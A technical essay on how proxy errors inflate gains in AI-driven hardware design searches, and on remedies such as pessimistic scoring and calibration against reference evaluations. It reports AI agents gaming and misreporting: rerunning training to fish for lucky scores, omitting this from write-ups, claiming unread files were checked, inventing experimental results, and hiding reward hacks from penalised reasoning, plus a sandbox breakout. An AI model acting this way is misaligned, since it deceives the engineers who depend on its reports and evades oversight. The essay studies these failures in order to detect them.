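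The kernel search in *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) uses code inspection, isolation and prompts, but doesn't rely on the prompts for enforcement. It keeps the memory holding the correct answer allocated until the comparison ends, so no kernel can reuse that memory. A kernel that fails any check cannot become the best attempt, however fast it runs.

In *CHIA*, Cui, Hermida-Rivera and colleagues (2026) isolate their agents completely from the tests. The agents add new instructions to a processor design and receive only the information they need to fix a failure. The setup assumes that an agent may be unreliable but is not malicious. That assumption has looked less safe since a model broke out of its sandbox in July 2026.

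Prompts are still useful because they can reduce the time a search spends on invalid designs. They can also state requirements that no program can check, such as ArchAgent's storage limit, but someone then has to check those requirements by hand.

### Marking down uncertain designs

Pessimistic scoring is meant for errors that nobody has identified. The search ranks designs by

pessimistic score = predicted gain − k × estimated uncertainty,

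where k sets the degree of caution. Suppose design A has a predicted gain of 8 points with an uncertainty of 5, and design B has a predicted gain of 6 with an uncertainty of 1. Ranked by prediction alone, A wins. With k = 1, A scores 3 and B scores 5, so B wins. The ranking flips at k = 0.5, where both score 5.5.

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) compared a pessimistic method with picking the highest-scoring of N answers from a language model. As N grew, picking the highest score eventually gave worse answers, while the pessimistic method kept its gains. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proves that, in a simplified case with normally distributed rewards, pessimism with the right settings does strictly better than picking the highest score.

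Subtracting the uncertainty also rejects some designs that really are better. A design with a predicted gain of 12 and an uncertainty of 8 would score 4 and rank below B, even if the prediction was exactly right. If the team can still run reference evaluations, a design like this is the one to test. For this reason, Bayesian optimisation often *adds* a multiple of the uncertainty during the search. Subtracting it makes more sense when choosing a design that nobody will check further.

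Pessimism fails when the estimate of uncertainty is too low. Policy12 would have got the same false score on every run, so an uncertainty estimate based on repeated runs would have been zero.

### Conservative surrogates and ensembles

The usual way to estimate a surrogate's uncertainty is to train several models from different random starting points and measure how much they disagree. The search can then use the average prediction of this *ensemble* or, more cautiously, the lowest. But models trained on the same examples can make the same mistake, as when five of seven learned database models wrongly predicted that an index would be faster.

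Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, built the caution into the training. Their method repeatedly searches for designs that the surrogate overrates and lowers its predictions for them:

1. Start from designs in the training data and take 50 gradient steps in the direction that raises the surrogate's prediction.
2. Adjust the surrogate to lower its predictions for the designs this reaches, raise its predictions for the training designs, and still fit the measured results.
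3. Repeat with the adjusted surrogate.

The training minimises

½ × average squared error + α × (average prediction for the designs reached − average prediction for the training designs).

If α is too small, the surrogate still overestimates, and if it is too large, the search never leaves the training data. Since the right α depends on the scale of the problem, Trabucco and colleagues fixed the permitted difference between the two averages and let the program adjust α.

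Tests of the conservative surrogate covered seven tasks, including the design of superconductors, robot bodies and DNA sequences. Its normalised score averaged 0.985, compared with 0.750 for a single ordinary surrogate, 0.829 for an ensemble's lowest prediction and 0.852 for its average prediction. On one robot, the ordinary surrogate led to a design that scored 0.293, although the training data contained one that scored 0.565. The ensembles reached 0.479 and 0.445, still below that training design. The conservative surrogate beat the best training example on all seven tasks.

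For DNA sequences only eight letters long, it scored 0.945, slightly below the ordinary surrogate's 0.977, though the difference is about as large as the variation between runs. Each method submitted 128 designs per task and received the true score of the best one, so a company that can build only one design shouldn't expect results this good.

Trabucco and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions and with a large enough α, the surrogate does not on average overestimate the designs for which it was trained to predict lower values. It can still overestimate an individual design. They also limit the final search to 50 steps, because training lowered the predictions only for designs within that distance of the data.

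### Varying the simulator

Changing a detail that the simulator gets wrong between runs can expose designs that depend on it. In 1995 Nick Jakobi, Phil Husbands and Inman Harvey evolved controllers for a small wheeled robot in simulators with no noise, with about as much noise as the real robot's sensors and motors, and with twice as much. The controllers evolved with realistic noise worked best on the real robot. Controllers evolved without noise could rely on exact readings that a real sensor never gives, while those evolved with too much could need the noise to work.

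In 1997 Jakobi took the idea further, proposing to model the few features that a behaviour should depend on and vary everything else so widely between trials that no successful controller could rely on it. Robotics researchers now use a similar method called *domain randomisation*. In 2017 Josh Tobin and colleagues trained a network only on simulated images with random colours, lighting and camera positions, and it located real objects to within about 1.5 centimetres.

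An engineer designing a processor might vary the simulator's memory delay. Suppose design A gains 10 points when main memory takes 200 cycles but loses 2 points at any other delay, while design B gains 3 points at every delay. A wins if the simulator always uses 200 cycles. Averaged over every whole number of cycles from 180 to 220, A loses about 1.7 points and B gains 3.

Each extra setting adds a simulation per candidate. Random settings also add luck to the scores, because a candidate that draws easy settings scores higher. Testing all the candidates in a generation on the same settings removes most of that luck, and drawing new settings for the next generation makes it harder for the search to fit designs to particular settings. If the ranges are too wide, the search favors designs that guard against conditions that will never occur.

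Randomisation does nothing about an effect that is missing from every version of the simulator. Policy12's writes would have vanished at any memory delay.

### Stopping early

Target performance often rises and then falls as a search pushes the proxy score higher, so stopping near the peak avoids the loss. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) calculates this effect for an artificial example with a few possible outputs. As the optimiser gives more weight to the proxy, the true reward rises from 0.31 to about 0.67, then falls to 0.40.

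Finding the peak is difficult. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that at least one turning point exists under its assumptions, and its algorithm locates the point exactly in an example with a known true reward. A design team doesn't know the true reward and has to estimate it by running the reference evaluation on the leading design from time to time. Suppose the leader's proxy gain is 4 points after 100 candidates, 7 after 1,000 and 20 after 3,000, while its gain under the reference evaluation is 0.9, 1.4 and 0. The team should stop and use the leader from 1,000 candidates. If it saved that design, searching past the peak wasted only computing time.

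Stopping early can also lose real gains, since a longer search keeps finding better designs if the errors are independent and normally distributed. In other cases, even a short search does harm. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* includes a second proxy that overrates an already common output, and optimizing that proxy lowers the true reward from the start. A loophole found among the first few candidates has the same effect.

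### Drawing at random from the top fraction

The highest score is the most likely to come from a huge error. *Quantilization*, which Jessica Taylor proposed in a 2016 paper, chooses at random from the top fraction q of candidates instead of taking the top scorer. The candidates must come from a source whose typical output is acceptable, such as designs that engineers might plausibly have made. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) explains that quantilization chooses any given candidate at most 1/q times as often as the source produces it. If q is 1 per cent, a rare bad design is therefore at most 100 times as common as in the source.

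Take the earlier example of a loophole that 1 design in 10,000 triggers, which shows 20 points and is worth nothing.

| Choice | Chance of getting the loophole | Average real gain |
|---|---|---|
| Random draw from the top 10% | 0.1% | 0.8 |
| Random draw from the top 1% | 1% | 1.2 |
| Random draw from the top 0.1% | 10% | 1.4 |
| Highest-scoring of 10,000 | 63% | 0.6 |

The random draws do better because their much lower risk outweighs their lower scores. Without the loophole, the highest-scoring design would have a real gain of 1.7 points and beat all three.

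*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) proves a related bound for an agent that can settle in any state it chooses, with rewards between 0 and 1. If at most 0.1 per cent of states report a false reward and high rewards are common enough, choosing at random among the high-reward states loses at most about 0.06 compared with the best possible result. Occasional random actions don't give the same protection, because when most actions lead to the corrupted state, a random one usually does too. By the same reasoning, raising the mutation rate in an evolutionary search doesn't give the same protection as choosing the final design at random from the high-scoring ones.

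Carey tested quantilization on two simulated control tasks and a pinball game, using human play as the source. It had a higher true score than full optimisation on all three. Compared with imitating the human players, it did much better on one task, though only at its strictest setting, and somewhat worse on the other two. Carey also showed that quantilization's guarantee depends on a limit on how far the proxy can underestimate a design. Without that limit, plain imitation has the better guarantee.

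The source of candidates matters as much as the fraction. After a few generations of evolution, most of the population may carry the same exploit, in which case drawing from its top 1 per cent offers no protection. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), in which Taylor's institute announced the method, adds that the method behaves poorly in repeated games. Repetition is also a problem in chip design. If a team chooses 100 blocks separately, each with a 1 per cent chance of containing a loophole, the chance that at least one does is 63 per cent.

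A related method subtracts a penalty from the score when the search moves away from trusted behaviour. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives an example from simulated traffic, where a program raised its score by making cars wait indefinitely on a motorway slip road. Human drivers hardly ever do this, so the penalty discourages it. The penalty would also discourage a good cache policy that differed from all earlier ones. Staying close to familiar designs does not help if the proxy already overrates them. In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, a search that used the second proxy and was limited to small changes still cut the true reward from 0.31 to 0.04.

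### Feeding reference results back into the search

The most direct way to correct a proxy is to run the reference evaluation during the search and use the results, as TVM does when it retrains its cost model.

Cui and colleagues used the same approach to correct a simulator. An AI agent rewrote parts of gem5, a fast simulator, to make its cycle counts match those of the reference, a slower simulation of a processor's full hardware description. About halfway through, the researchers let the agent compare its changes with the reference before submitting them, and many more rounds brought an improvement than before. After 202 rounds over ten and a half days, the average error on 36 small test programs was no more than 3 per cent.

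The agent also began to overfit the training programs. In one late round it added a setting that switched off a delay after a certain number of uses, and said it had calibrated the number to the inner loop of one program. In the same round, the simulator became much less accurate on a program the agent had never seen. Across all such withheld programs, the average error in the best round was just under 7 per cent, more than twice the error on the training programs. This slightly understates the error to expect on new programs, because the withheld programs were used to choose the best round.

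*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports a larger drop for a language model tuned to grade the output of other models. The model agreed with human graders 80 per cent of the time on the 15 directories used for tuning, but only 51.9 per cent on the full set of 54 code repositories.

A search can overfit even if no agent writes special cases. If reference measurements vary with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of 100 equally good designs will appear to gain about 2.5 points. The final check therefore has to use data that hasn't influenced the search or anyone's choice among its results.

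### Matching the measure to the error

Most searches need several of these measures, because each leaves some errors untouched.

| Measure | Errors it addresses | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Repair the loophole and rescore | A known bug | The next bug; old scores or notes that survive the repair |
| Penalty | Known behaviour that gets worse by degrees | An exploit worth more than the penalty |
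| Enforced check | Known violations that a program can detect | Violations that nobody thought to check for |
| Instruction in a prompt | Known requirements that no program can check | An agent that ignores it |
| Pessimistic scoring | Large errors on designs with uncertain scores | A bug that gives the same wrong score every time |
| Ensemble of surrogates | Errors that differ between models | Mistakes that all the models share |
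| Conservative surrogate | Overestimates outside the training data | Errors in the training data; a search that goes too far from it |
| Varying the simulator | Wrong values and reliance on exact settings | Effects missing from every version |
| Stopping early | Errors that grow as the search continues | A loophole found at the start |
| Random draw from the top fraction | Rare, large overestimates | Common errors; a population that has inherited an exploit |
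| Feeding back reference results | Proxy errors on the designs being selected | Errors in the reference; overfitting to it |

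## Reading the system's explanation of its own gain

A genetic algorithm returns a design and a score, while an AI agent can also explain why the design works, which of its parts matter and how it differs from earlier ones. Engineers tend to trust a colleague who can explain a result, because people who have fooled themselves often get stuck partway through the explanation. A language model seldom gets stuck and can fluently explain a gain that exists only on the proxy.

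### True sentences about a false gain

Policy12 was the cache policy that was fast because writes vanished in ChampSim. The write-up below, including its ablation result, is hypothetical, but a language model could easily produce something like it from the policy's code and the simulator's output.

> Policy12 keeps data out of the last-level cache if the program is unlikely to read it soon. Most writes fall into this group, so they bypass the cache. This leaves more room for useful data and reduces the number of writes to main memory. Policy12 is 3 per cent faster than Mockingjay without prefetching and 4 per cent faster with it. When we made it store every write, almost all of the gain disappeared.

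Every sentence is true inside the simulator, but on a real chip the claim about main memory would normally be false. A cache that keeps written data can merge several writes to the same place into one, so bypassing it should increase the number of writes to memory. A cache specialist might notice this, but most readers would see the lower number as another advantage.

The model can write this explanation without being dishonest. It has the policy's code, the scores and the simulator's counters, and an explanation based on those counters repeats their errors. Beyond these, it can draw only on general knowledge of hardware, which may be enough to spot the problem if the model applies it.

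A convincing explanation is weak evidence that a gain is real. Suppose that 200 of every 1,000 gains a search reports are real, and that the model gives a convincing explanation for 95 per cent of the real gains and 90 per cent of the false ones. Then 190 real gains and 720 false ones have convincing explanations, so a convincing explanation raises the chance that a gain is real from 20 per cent to about 21 per cent.

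The two kinds of gain are hard to tell apart in one published case. In *Do AI Agents Understand Computer Architecture?* (Sharan, Chirkov and Abbasloo, 2026), an agent used a cost model to design a graphics processor within a fixed chip area. In one run, the agent made its largest improvement after reading how the model calculates area. The formula used the number of multiplications per cycle but did not include the shape of the tile, which is the block of numbers that a matrix unit handles at once. The agent concluded that "enlarging the MMA tile is essentially free in area" and chose a larger one. Its score improved from 0.464 to 0.410 (lower is better).

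The agent was right about the cost model. On a real chip, a larger tile might well need more wiring and more storage for its inputs, in which case the agent had found an omission in the model and described it as an opportunity. Sharan and colleagues reasonably treat the episode as a sign that the agent was reasoning about hardware. They also warn against concluding that its final design is a better chip because it beat a modelled Nvidia H200 by 5.4 per cent.

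### What an ablation can show

An ablation removes one part of a design and measures the design again. If the score drops, the write-up credits that part with the difference. But

drop in score = real contribution of the part + error that the part causes,

and an ablation on the proxy measures only the total. With Policy12, the whole drop would be error. Repeating the ablation would give the same answer, even on new recordings.

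A large drop in an ablation still helps an engineer find the code to inspect. If bypassing writes supplies the whole gain, the engineer knows to check how the simulator handles a bypassed write. Policy31's ablation, for example, identified the two mechanisms behind most of the policy's gain.

A small drop can refute an explanation. If removing the supposed key idea hardly changes the score, the idea is probably not the reason for the gain, even on the proxy. (It may be if another part of the design does the same job.)

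Even on a perfect simulator, an ablation can exaggerate how much a part contributes, because the search has tuned the rest of the design to suit that part. Suppose a design scores 103, falls to 97 without its new predictor, and recovers to 102 once the search has retuned the other settings. The predictor is then worth 1 point, although a simple ablation would put its value at 6.

### Asking for the result in advance

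An agent that understands its design should be able to predict roughly how the design will perform before anyone simulates it. *ArchEval*, a benchmark Wang and colleagues published in July 2026, tests this. Its 20 problems use eight simulators and range from branch predictors and cache policies to how chips in a cluster exchange data.

Each problem comes with three levels of support. With full support, the agent gets a prepared test program and can submit designs repeatedly. With source code only, it has to build its own experiments, and the run ends at the first valid official result. With no simulator, it gets a description of the workload and has to write its own performance model and predict the result before submitting.

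| Agent | Full support | Source code only | No simulator | Overestimated its own design | Passed the modelling check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.74 | 1.88 | 1.21 | 65% | 15% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.75 | 1.32 | 0.72 | 100% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1.68 | 1.90 | 0.61 | 100% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.45 | 82% | 0% |

The middle columns give average performance relative to a baseline design, which scores 1. The last two columns describe the runs without a simulator. Of the 80 designs the agents submitted in those runs, 56 worked and met the constraints, but 31 of the 56 were worse than the baseline. In 19 cases the agent had predicted an improvement and the simulator showed a loss.

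GPT-5.5 predicted that its design for a memory controller would reach 41.8 gigabytes a second, compared with 38.6 for the baseline, a gain of 8 per cent. The simulator gave 62.9 for the design and 72.5 for the baseline, a loss of 13 per cent. GPT-5.5 also gave a range for each of its predictions, and the simulator's result fell within that range only 15 per cent of the time.

The 15 per cent in the table's last column is the share of problems on which GPT-5.5 passed the check, three out of 20. To pass, an agent had to write a working model, have at least three of its candidate designs run in the simulator, and rank them with a Kendall's τ of at least 0.6, or about 80 per cent of pairs in the right order. In 11 of the 17 failures, GPT-5.5 hadn't produced enough for a comparison, usually because too few of its candidates ran. On the nine problems that allowed a comparison, its median τ was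 0.20, or about 60 per cent of pairs in the right order, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

The size of the gain didn't show whether the agent's model was right. On a problem about the sizes and arrangement of a processor's caches, GPT-5.5's model ranked its candidates in exactly the reverse of the simulator's order, yet the design it submitted scored 1.88 times the baseline. On a prefetcher problem, its model ranked every candidate correctly, but the design was only 4 per cent better than the baseline.

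Wang and colleagues ran each agent once per problem at each level and call the results preliminary. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5.5, and newer models may predict better. The benchmark also uses the simulator's output as ground truth, so it measures how well agents predict a proxy for a manufactured chip. Predicting the chip itself is presumably harder.

### What the write-ups leave out

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked two agents, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a way of training language models. Each agent had 3,000 hours of GPU time. Epoch compared their methods with a recent method developed by humans that neither model had seen. Sol's method achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for its slower training, and Fable 5's achieved no improvement.

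Both agents implied in their reports that they had succeeded. When they stopped making progress, they repeated almost identical training runs, which made a high score by chance more likely. In its transcript, Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". It mentioned them only in passing in its final write-up, and Sol left its reruns out.

The write-ups also described the new mechanisms in detail, although the mechanisms did little, and barely mentioned the earlier work behind them. Owen and Bye judged that the write-ups weren't directly untrue but omitted that the methods were unhelpful, already known, or both. Newer models' write-ups had the same problem. Fable 5.1 presented one change as its main novelty, although an ablation would have shown that it contributed little to the score.

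Systems that write whole research papers have similar problems. In 2025 Ziming Luo, Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Nihar Shah tested two open-source ones for four faults: choosing unsuitable benchmarks, letting test data leak into training, misusing measures of success, and deciding which results to report after seeing them. They found several. These were far easier to detect from the logs and code than from the finished paper, so they recommended that journals require the logs and code.

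Agents also report checks they never made. NolanSmyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do*, asked 12 agents to review collections of code or documents, then compared each final report with the transcript. In two thirds of the runs, the agent left some files unopened. In about four out of five of those runs, it didn't tell the user, and it often claimed to have read everything. Agents missed planted defects almost twice as often in runs with false claims as in runs where they opened every file. If an agent writes that it checked a simulator's source code for unsupported behaviour, an engineer can look in the log to see which files it opened.

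Sometimes the system's write-up describes a different design from the one it submitted. In one ArchEval run, Gemma 4 described a branch predictor with a single table of past branches, but the code it submitted combined two predictors and a third component that chose between them. The write-up didn't explain the score, because the score was for the code.

A subtler mismatch appeared in five versions of an ArchEval problem that differed only in how the chips had to exchange data. Three of the four agents chose the same ring pattern for all five, including Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which wrote a workload analysis on 94 per cent of the problems that called for one. GPT-5.5 used three different patterns. If a report says that a design suits its workload, giving the agent a different workload is a quick way to check whether the analysis influenced the design.

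### Whether readers notice

In 2024, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues trained language models to produce answers that people would approve of. People had 3 to 10 minutes to judge each answer. The training made the answers more convincing but no more accurate. After it, people accepted wrong answers more often, by 24 percentage points on questions about a long text and 18 points on programming problems. Some faulty programs passed every test the judges had written, and the trained models' code was harder to read than before.

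Those models are long out of date, but later studies with ordinary chatbots also found that explanations persuade people of wrong answers. In 2025 Sunnie Kim and colleagues found that explanations made people rely more on a language model's answers, whether right or wrong. People relied less on the wrong ones when the model gave sources or its explanation contradicted itself. That year Mark Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made readers more confident, even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate.

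Explanations can help when they make an answer easy to check. In 2023 Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues had people solve mazes with advice from a simulated AI. Explanations reduced people's reliance on bad advice when checking the suggested route took much less effort than solving the maze. A report on a cache policy is harder to check than a route through a maze, because readers can't tell from the report whether the writes reached memory.

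Most people in these studies were not specialists and spent only minutes on each answer. Engineers reviewing a processor design have more knowledge and more time. Epoch's researchers caught the inflated results by checking every result themselves, but this used up much of the time the agents were supposed to save.

### Penalising what a model writes

The text a model writes while working is often more candid than its final report, as Fable 5's remark about fishing shows. Using that text to punish cheating can lead the model to keep cheating but stop writing about it.

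In a small training run, separate from any production model, Google accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts affect the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details, and Cheng (2026) quotes the main figures from it in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During training, the frequency of words associated with reward hacking fell by 61 per cent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26 per cent. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. If the number of hacks also rose by 26 per cent, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the episode as a reason why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

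In a comparable run where the scoring no longer had access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the change, though the runs were small. The size of the effect may also vary between models. Cheng points out that Gemini models are better than OpenAI's at controlling what they write in their reasoning.

A design team can get the same result without training a model. Suppose 100 candidates in a search use an exploit, and the agent mentions it in its notes for 89 of them. If the team discards those 89, the other 11 outscore the designs that don't use the exploit. Those 11 and their notes, which don't mention the exploit, become the examples for the next round. After a few rounds, the team will no longer be able to detect the exploit by reading the notes. A team that learns of an exploit from the notes should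 repair the simulator and retest all the candidates, but should not score candidates on the wording of their notes.

### Predictions that could fail

The best argument for asking a system to explain its gain is that engineers can check a specific explanation and find out if it is wrong. Wang and colleagues recommend that agents submit a performance model, a predicted result and an uncertainty estimate with every design, and that engineers treat these as hypotheses to test.

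*DUET* (Smith, Adhikary and colleagues, 2025) presents an agent that works this way on hardware descriptions. In one example, the agent predicted that a communication circuit would hold its clock line low under certain conditions to make the other chip wait. It simulated those conditions, but the line stayed high. The agent concluded that it had probably raised the clock too early, and corrected its description.

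Smith and colleagues then asked agents to prove ten properties of an arbiter, a circuit that shares a resource among several users. An agent that could run experiments proved six, while an agent that only read the code and the proof tool's results proved three. The test used one simple circuit and one attempt at each property, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

Without experiments, the agent also proved a vacuous statement, true only because the situation it describes never arises. Explanations of designs can be similarly empty. Almost any measurement is compatible with "the policy makes better use of the cache", but many would contradict "the policy will increase writes to main memory by about a tenth".

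Agents can cheat on experiments as well. Some of Smith and colleagues' agents were supposed to reproduce a fault by changing a circuit's inputs, but they forced its outputs to the faulty values instead. Others accepted weak evidence or invented results. Requiring the agent to cite the experiment log for each claim reduced these problems.

In Sharan and colleagues' run, the agent's explanations failed several times. It decided the caches were larger than necessary and shrank them to make room for more processing units. One of the nine test programs then took 9 per cent longer, and the agent withdrew the claim. It also expected a large third-level cache to reduce accesses to main memory. It noticed that its first test of this idea had changed something else too, so it repeated the test properly and found the idea was wrong.

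All of these tests ran on the cost model that had produced the score, so they could show that the agent had misunderstood the cost model but not that the cost model was right. A false gain can pass many such tests. For example, the write-up of Policy12 implies that programs with more writes should gain more, and in ChampSim they probably would, because more of their writes would vanish.

Sharan and colleagues' main experiment has the same limit. They gave the agent the same design problem with all the names removed, so that it saw only 15 numbers between 0 and 1. Knowing what the settings meant evidently helped, since with names the agent's best designs averaged 12.3 per cent less running time and it needed 58 simulations instead of 194. But when a second agent criticised the proposals, the best design found without names was within 0.8 per cent of the best found with them. There were only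 five or six runs of each kind, but a search can evidently reach a high score without information about what is being designed, and both versions would have benefited equally from an omission in the cost model.

A prediction is useful if it would probably fail when the gain came from an error in the proxy. In the earlier example, 200 of the 1,000 reported gains were real. If a prediction holds for 90 per cent of the real gains and 10 per cent of the false ones, it holds for 180 real gains and 80 false ones. A gain that passes this test therefore has a 69 per cent chance of being real, compared with only 21 per cent for a gain with a convincing write-up.

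Most of the following questions ask for a prediction of this kind or for a fact that an engineer can look up.

| Question | What it would have shown about Policy12 |
|---|---|
| Which other quantity should change, and in which direction? | Writes to main memory should normally rise. In ChampSim they fell. |
| What should happen on another simulator? | If the other simulator passes the program's data through the cache, the program should still give the right answers. It wouldn't. |
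| Which rule or formula in the simulator does the gain depend on? | The ban on bypassing writes, which the fast build didn't enforce. |
| Which parts of the simulator did the agent read? | The log would show whether it had seen that ban. |
| Does the code do what the write-up describes? | Yes, so this wouldn't have helped. It would have caught Gemma 4's branch predictor. |
| How many similar runs did the agent make, and what were their scores? | Nothing, because the error was the same in every run. It would have caught Fable 5's reruns. |

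The agent should write down its answers before anyone runs the tests, because a fluent model that has already seen the results can explain a rise in memory writes as easily as a fall.

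## Calibrating the proxy and deciding what to accept

An agent's prediction is a good test of a gain only if something better than the proxy checks it. A *calibration check* does this by comparing proxy scores with reference evaluations on the kind of design that the search selects. The people running the search should take these steps in order:

1. Write down the claim and the smallest real gain that would justify adopting a design.
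2. Reserve a reference evaluation that the search never sees.
3. Run the reference on some random candidates and on the *finalists*, the few candidates that rank highest on the proxy.
4. Estimate the average proxy error of each group separately.
5. Accept a design, correct the scores, or reject whatever failed.

### Fixing the claim and the threshold

*System Evaluation and Red-Teaming* (2026), a chapter of Architecture 2.0, separates claims about one design, one method, a whole automated system, and a workflow that includes the people who set up the system and check its output. Gupta and colleagues claim that Policy31 is 0.9 per cent faster than Mockingjay with prefetching on. They also claim that ArchAgent achieved its gains three to five times faster than people had, based on development times supplied by the creators of earlier policies. A perfect evaluation of Policy31 would settle only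 the first claim, because the second also depends on how many hours people spent preparing the search and checking its results.

The claim should name the existing design, the programs and the manufacturing technology, because a percentage measured under one set of conditions may not hold under another.

The threshold should come from the cost of adopting the design. If a redesign costs as much as a 2-point gain is worth, the threshold is 2 points. Requirements whose failure no gain can make up for, such as writes reaching memory, should be separate pass-or-fail conditions. The team should settle both the threshold and these conditions before anyone sees a reference result, because measuring ten finalists in three ways gives 30 opportunities for a lucky result. If each measurement has an independent 5 per cent chance of looking good by luck, the chance that at least one will is 79 per cent.

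### Choosing the reference

Hiding the reference from the search is not enough, because a hidden evaluation can share the proxy's errors. ArchAgent used billion-instruction runs for validation, which fairly tested whether a policy suited more than a short stretch of each program. But those runs would not have exposed the problem with Policy12, because its writes vanish in long runs too. The short and long runs would have agreed, so the measured error would have been close to zero.

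| Suspected error | A reference that could expose it | A reference that would share it |
|---|---|---|
| The design fits short stretches of the programs | Much longer runs | Repeats of the same short runs |
| The fast build omits a check | The debug build, or a simulator that carries the program's data | Longer runs of the fast build |
| The design fits the search's programs | Programs that the search never ran | Longer runs of the same programs |
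| The design forces a slower clock | Synthesis into logic gates | Any simulator that only counts cycles |

Some searches can edit the tests or constraints used to evaluate them, for example by loosening a timing limit. For these searches, *System Evaluation and Red-Teaming* recommends an independent check that the evaluators own and the system cannot bypass or change.

### Testing random candidates and finalists

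In the earlier example, there are 10,000 candidates, real gains have a standard deviation of 1 point, and errors have a standard deviation of 2. Suppose the reference is exact, and the team runs it on 50 random candidates and the ten finalists.

| Group | Average proxy gain | Average real gain | Average proxy error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random candidates | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Top ten | 7.5 | 1.5 | 6.0 |

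These are expected values. In a single sample of 50, the average error would typically be within about 0.3 points of zero. The finalists' figure comes from the normal distribution, whose top 0.1 per cent averages 3.37 standard deviations above the mean. Multiplying by √5, the standard deviation of the proxy gains, gives an average proxy gain of 7.5, a fifth of which is real.

The proxy is unbiased for random candidates, so a team that tested only those would miss the large errors among the finalists. The proxy works the same way for both groups, but candidates with large errors in their favor are more likely to become finalists. This selection effect is called the optimizer's curse.

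The random sample can still predict the finalists' real gains. A line fitted to real gain against proxy gain in the sample has a slope of about 0.2, so finalists with a proxy gain of 7.5 points should have a real gain of about 1.5. With 50 designs, uncertainty in the slope gives this prediction an error of about 0.4 points. Testing the ten finalists directly gives their average real gain to within about 0.3 points, using a fifth as many reference runs. Direct testing also avoids extrapolation. The highest proxy gain among the 50 random designs is about 5 points, while the lowest among the finalists is about 7, and the random sample provides no evidence that the line continues that far.

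The main reason to test both groups is that comparing them can expose a loophole. According to the line, a design that shows a gain of 20 points should have a real gain of about 4. Individual designs scatter around the line with a standard deviation of about 0.9 points. If the reference gives zero for that design, the result is more than four standard deviations below the line, too far for ordinary error to be a reasonable explanation.

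### Correlation among finalists

Teams often judge a proxy by its correlation with the reference, but that correlation falls among finalists even if nothing is wrong. The finalists have nearly equal proxy scores, so the proxy can explain little of the difference in their real gains. Statisticians call this *restriction of range*. If r is the correlation over all candidates, and u is the standard deviation of the finalists' proxy scores divided by that of all candidates' scores, then

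correlation among finalists = r × u / √(1 − r² + r²u²).

In the example, r is 0.45 and u is 0.26, so the correlation falls to 0.13. In a sample of ten finalists, it would be negative more than a third of the time. The correlation also falls for better proxies. Sankaralingam cites an analytical model of AI chips whose predictions match production hardware with an R² of 0.895, or a correlation of about 0.95. If that correlation also held across a large set of new designs with normally distributed scores, it would be about 0.6 within the top 0.1 per cent.

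A low correlation among finalists is therefore a reason to use the reference to choose between them, but it doesn't justify discarding the proxy. The same effect may partly explain why Google's proxy cost ranked 30 good layouts of the Ariane processor hardly better than chance.

Average error matters as well, because adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the correlation. If the proxy overstated each finalist's gain by exactly 6 points, the correlation would be perfect and every reported gain would still be wrong. This matters most when a team compares designs from different sources. Suppose an engineer's own design, one of a handful, has a proxy gain of 3 points and a real gain of 2. It ranks far below finalists with proxy gains of 7.5, although their real gains average 1.5.

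### Accepting, correcting or rejecting

All ten finalists easily pass the 2-point threshold on the proxy, but only about three pass it on the reference. The team can accept the best of those if it also meets the pass-or-fail conditions, and should report the gain measured on the reference.

Errors in the reference also inflate the winner's score. If they have a standard deviation of half a point, the candidate that scores best of the ten will measure about 3.1 points, but its true value will be about 2.7. Measuring the winner once more on fresh programs removes this bias.

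Correction is appropriate when the finalists fall about as far as the random sample predicts. Dividing every score by five then gives the right expected gain without changing the ranking, and the proxy remains useful for deciding what to test next. If one family of designs falls further than another, each family needs its own correction, which changes the ranking.

If a finalist's score falls much further than predicted, the team needs to find out why before continuing the search. If the cause is a fault in the proxy, the team has to repair the proxy and rescore the stored candidates, because rejecting only that design would leave the fault affecting the scores of similar ones.

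### Spending a small reference budget

A proxy is still a good guide to which candidates to test when error makes up four fifths of its top scores. In the example, a team that runs the reference on ten random candidates and keeps the best gets a real gain of about 1.5 points, compared with about 2.9 if it tests the ten finalists instead.

| Finalists tested on the reference | Average real gain of the best one |
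|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 2.9 |
| 100 | 3.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.7 |
| All 10,000 | 3.9 |

The first ten runs bring more than half of the improvement that testing everything would. But these figures assume that the finalists' errors are independent. If all ten descend from one design that exploits a loophole, they will all fail, so the team should choose finalists from several design families.

*Running the Lighthouse Loop* (2026), another chapter of Architecture 2.0, gives an invented example in which a team that simulates only the top-ranked design would miss one that meets its limits. Three designs for an extended-reality device must process each frame within 8 milliseconds on no more than 3 watts. A quick estimate that ignores most data movement ranks a loosely attached accelerator first, at 4.5 milliseconds. A simulation that includes data movement puts it at 8.8 milliseconds and 3.2 watts,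 over both limits. The second-ranked design, which shares memory with the processor, takes 6.5 milliseconds in simulation, up from an estimated 6.0, and meets both limits.

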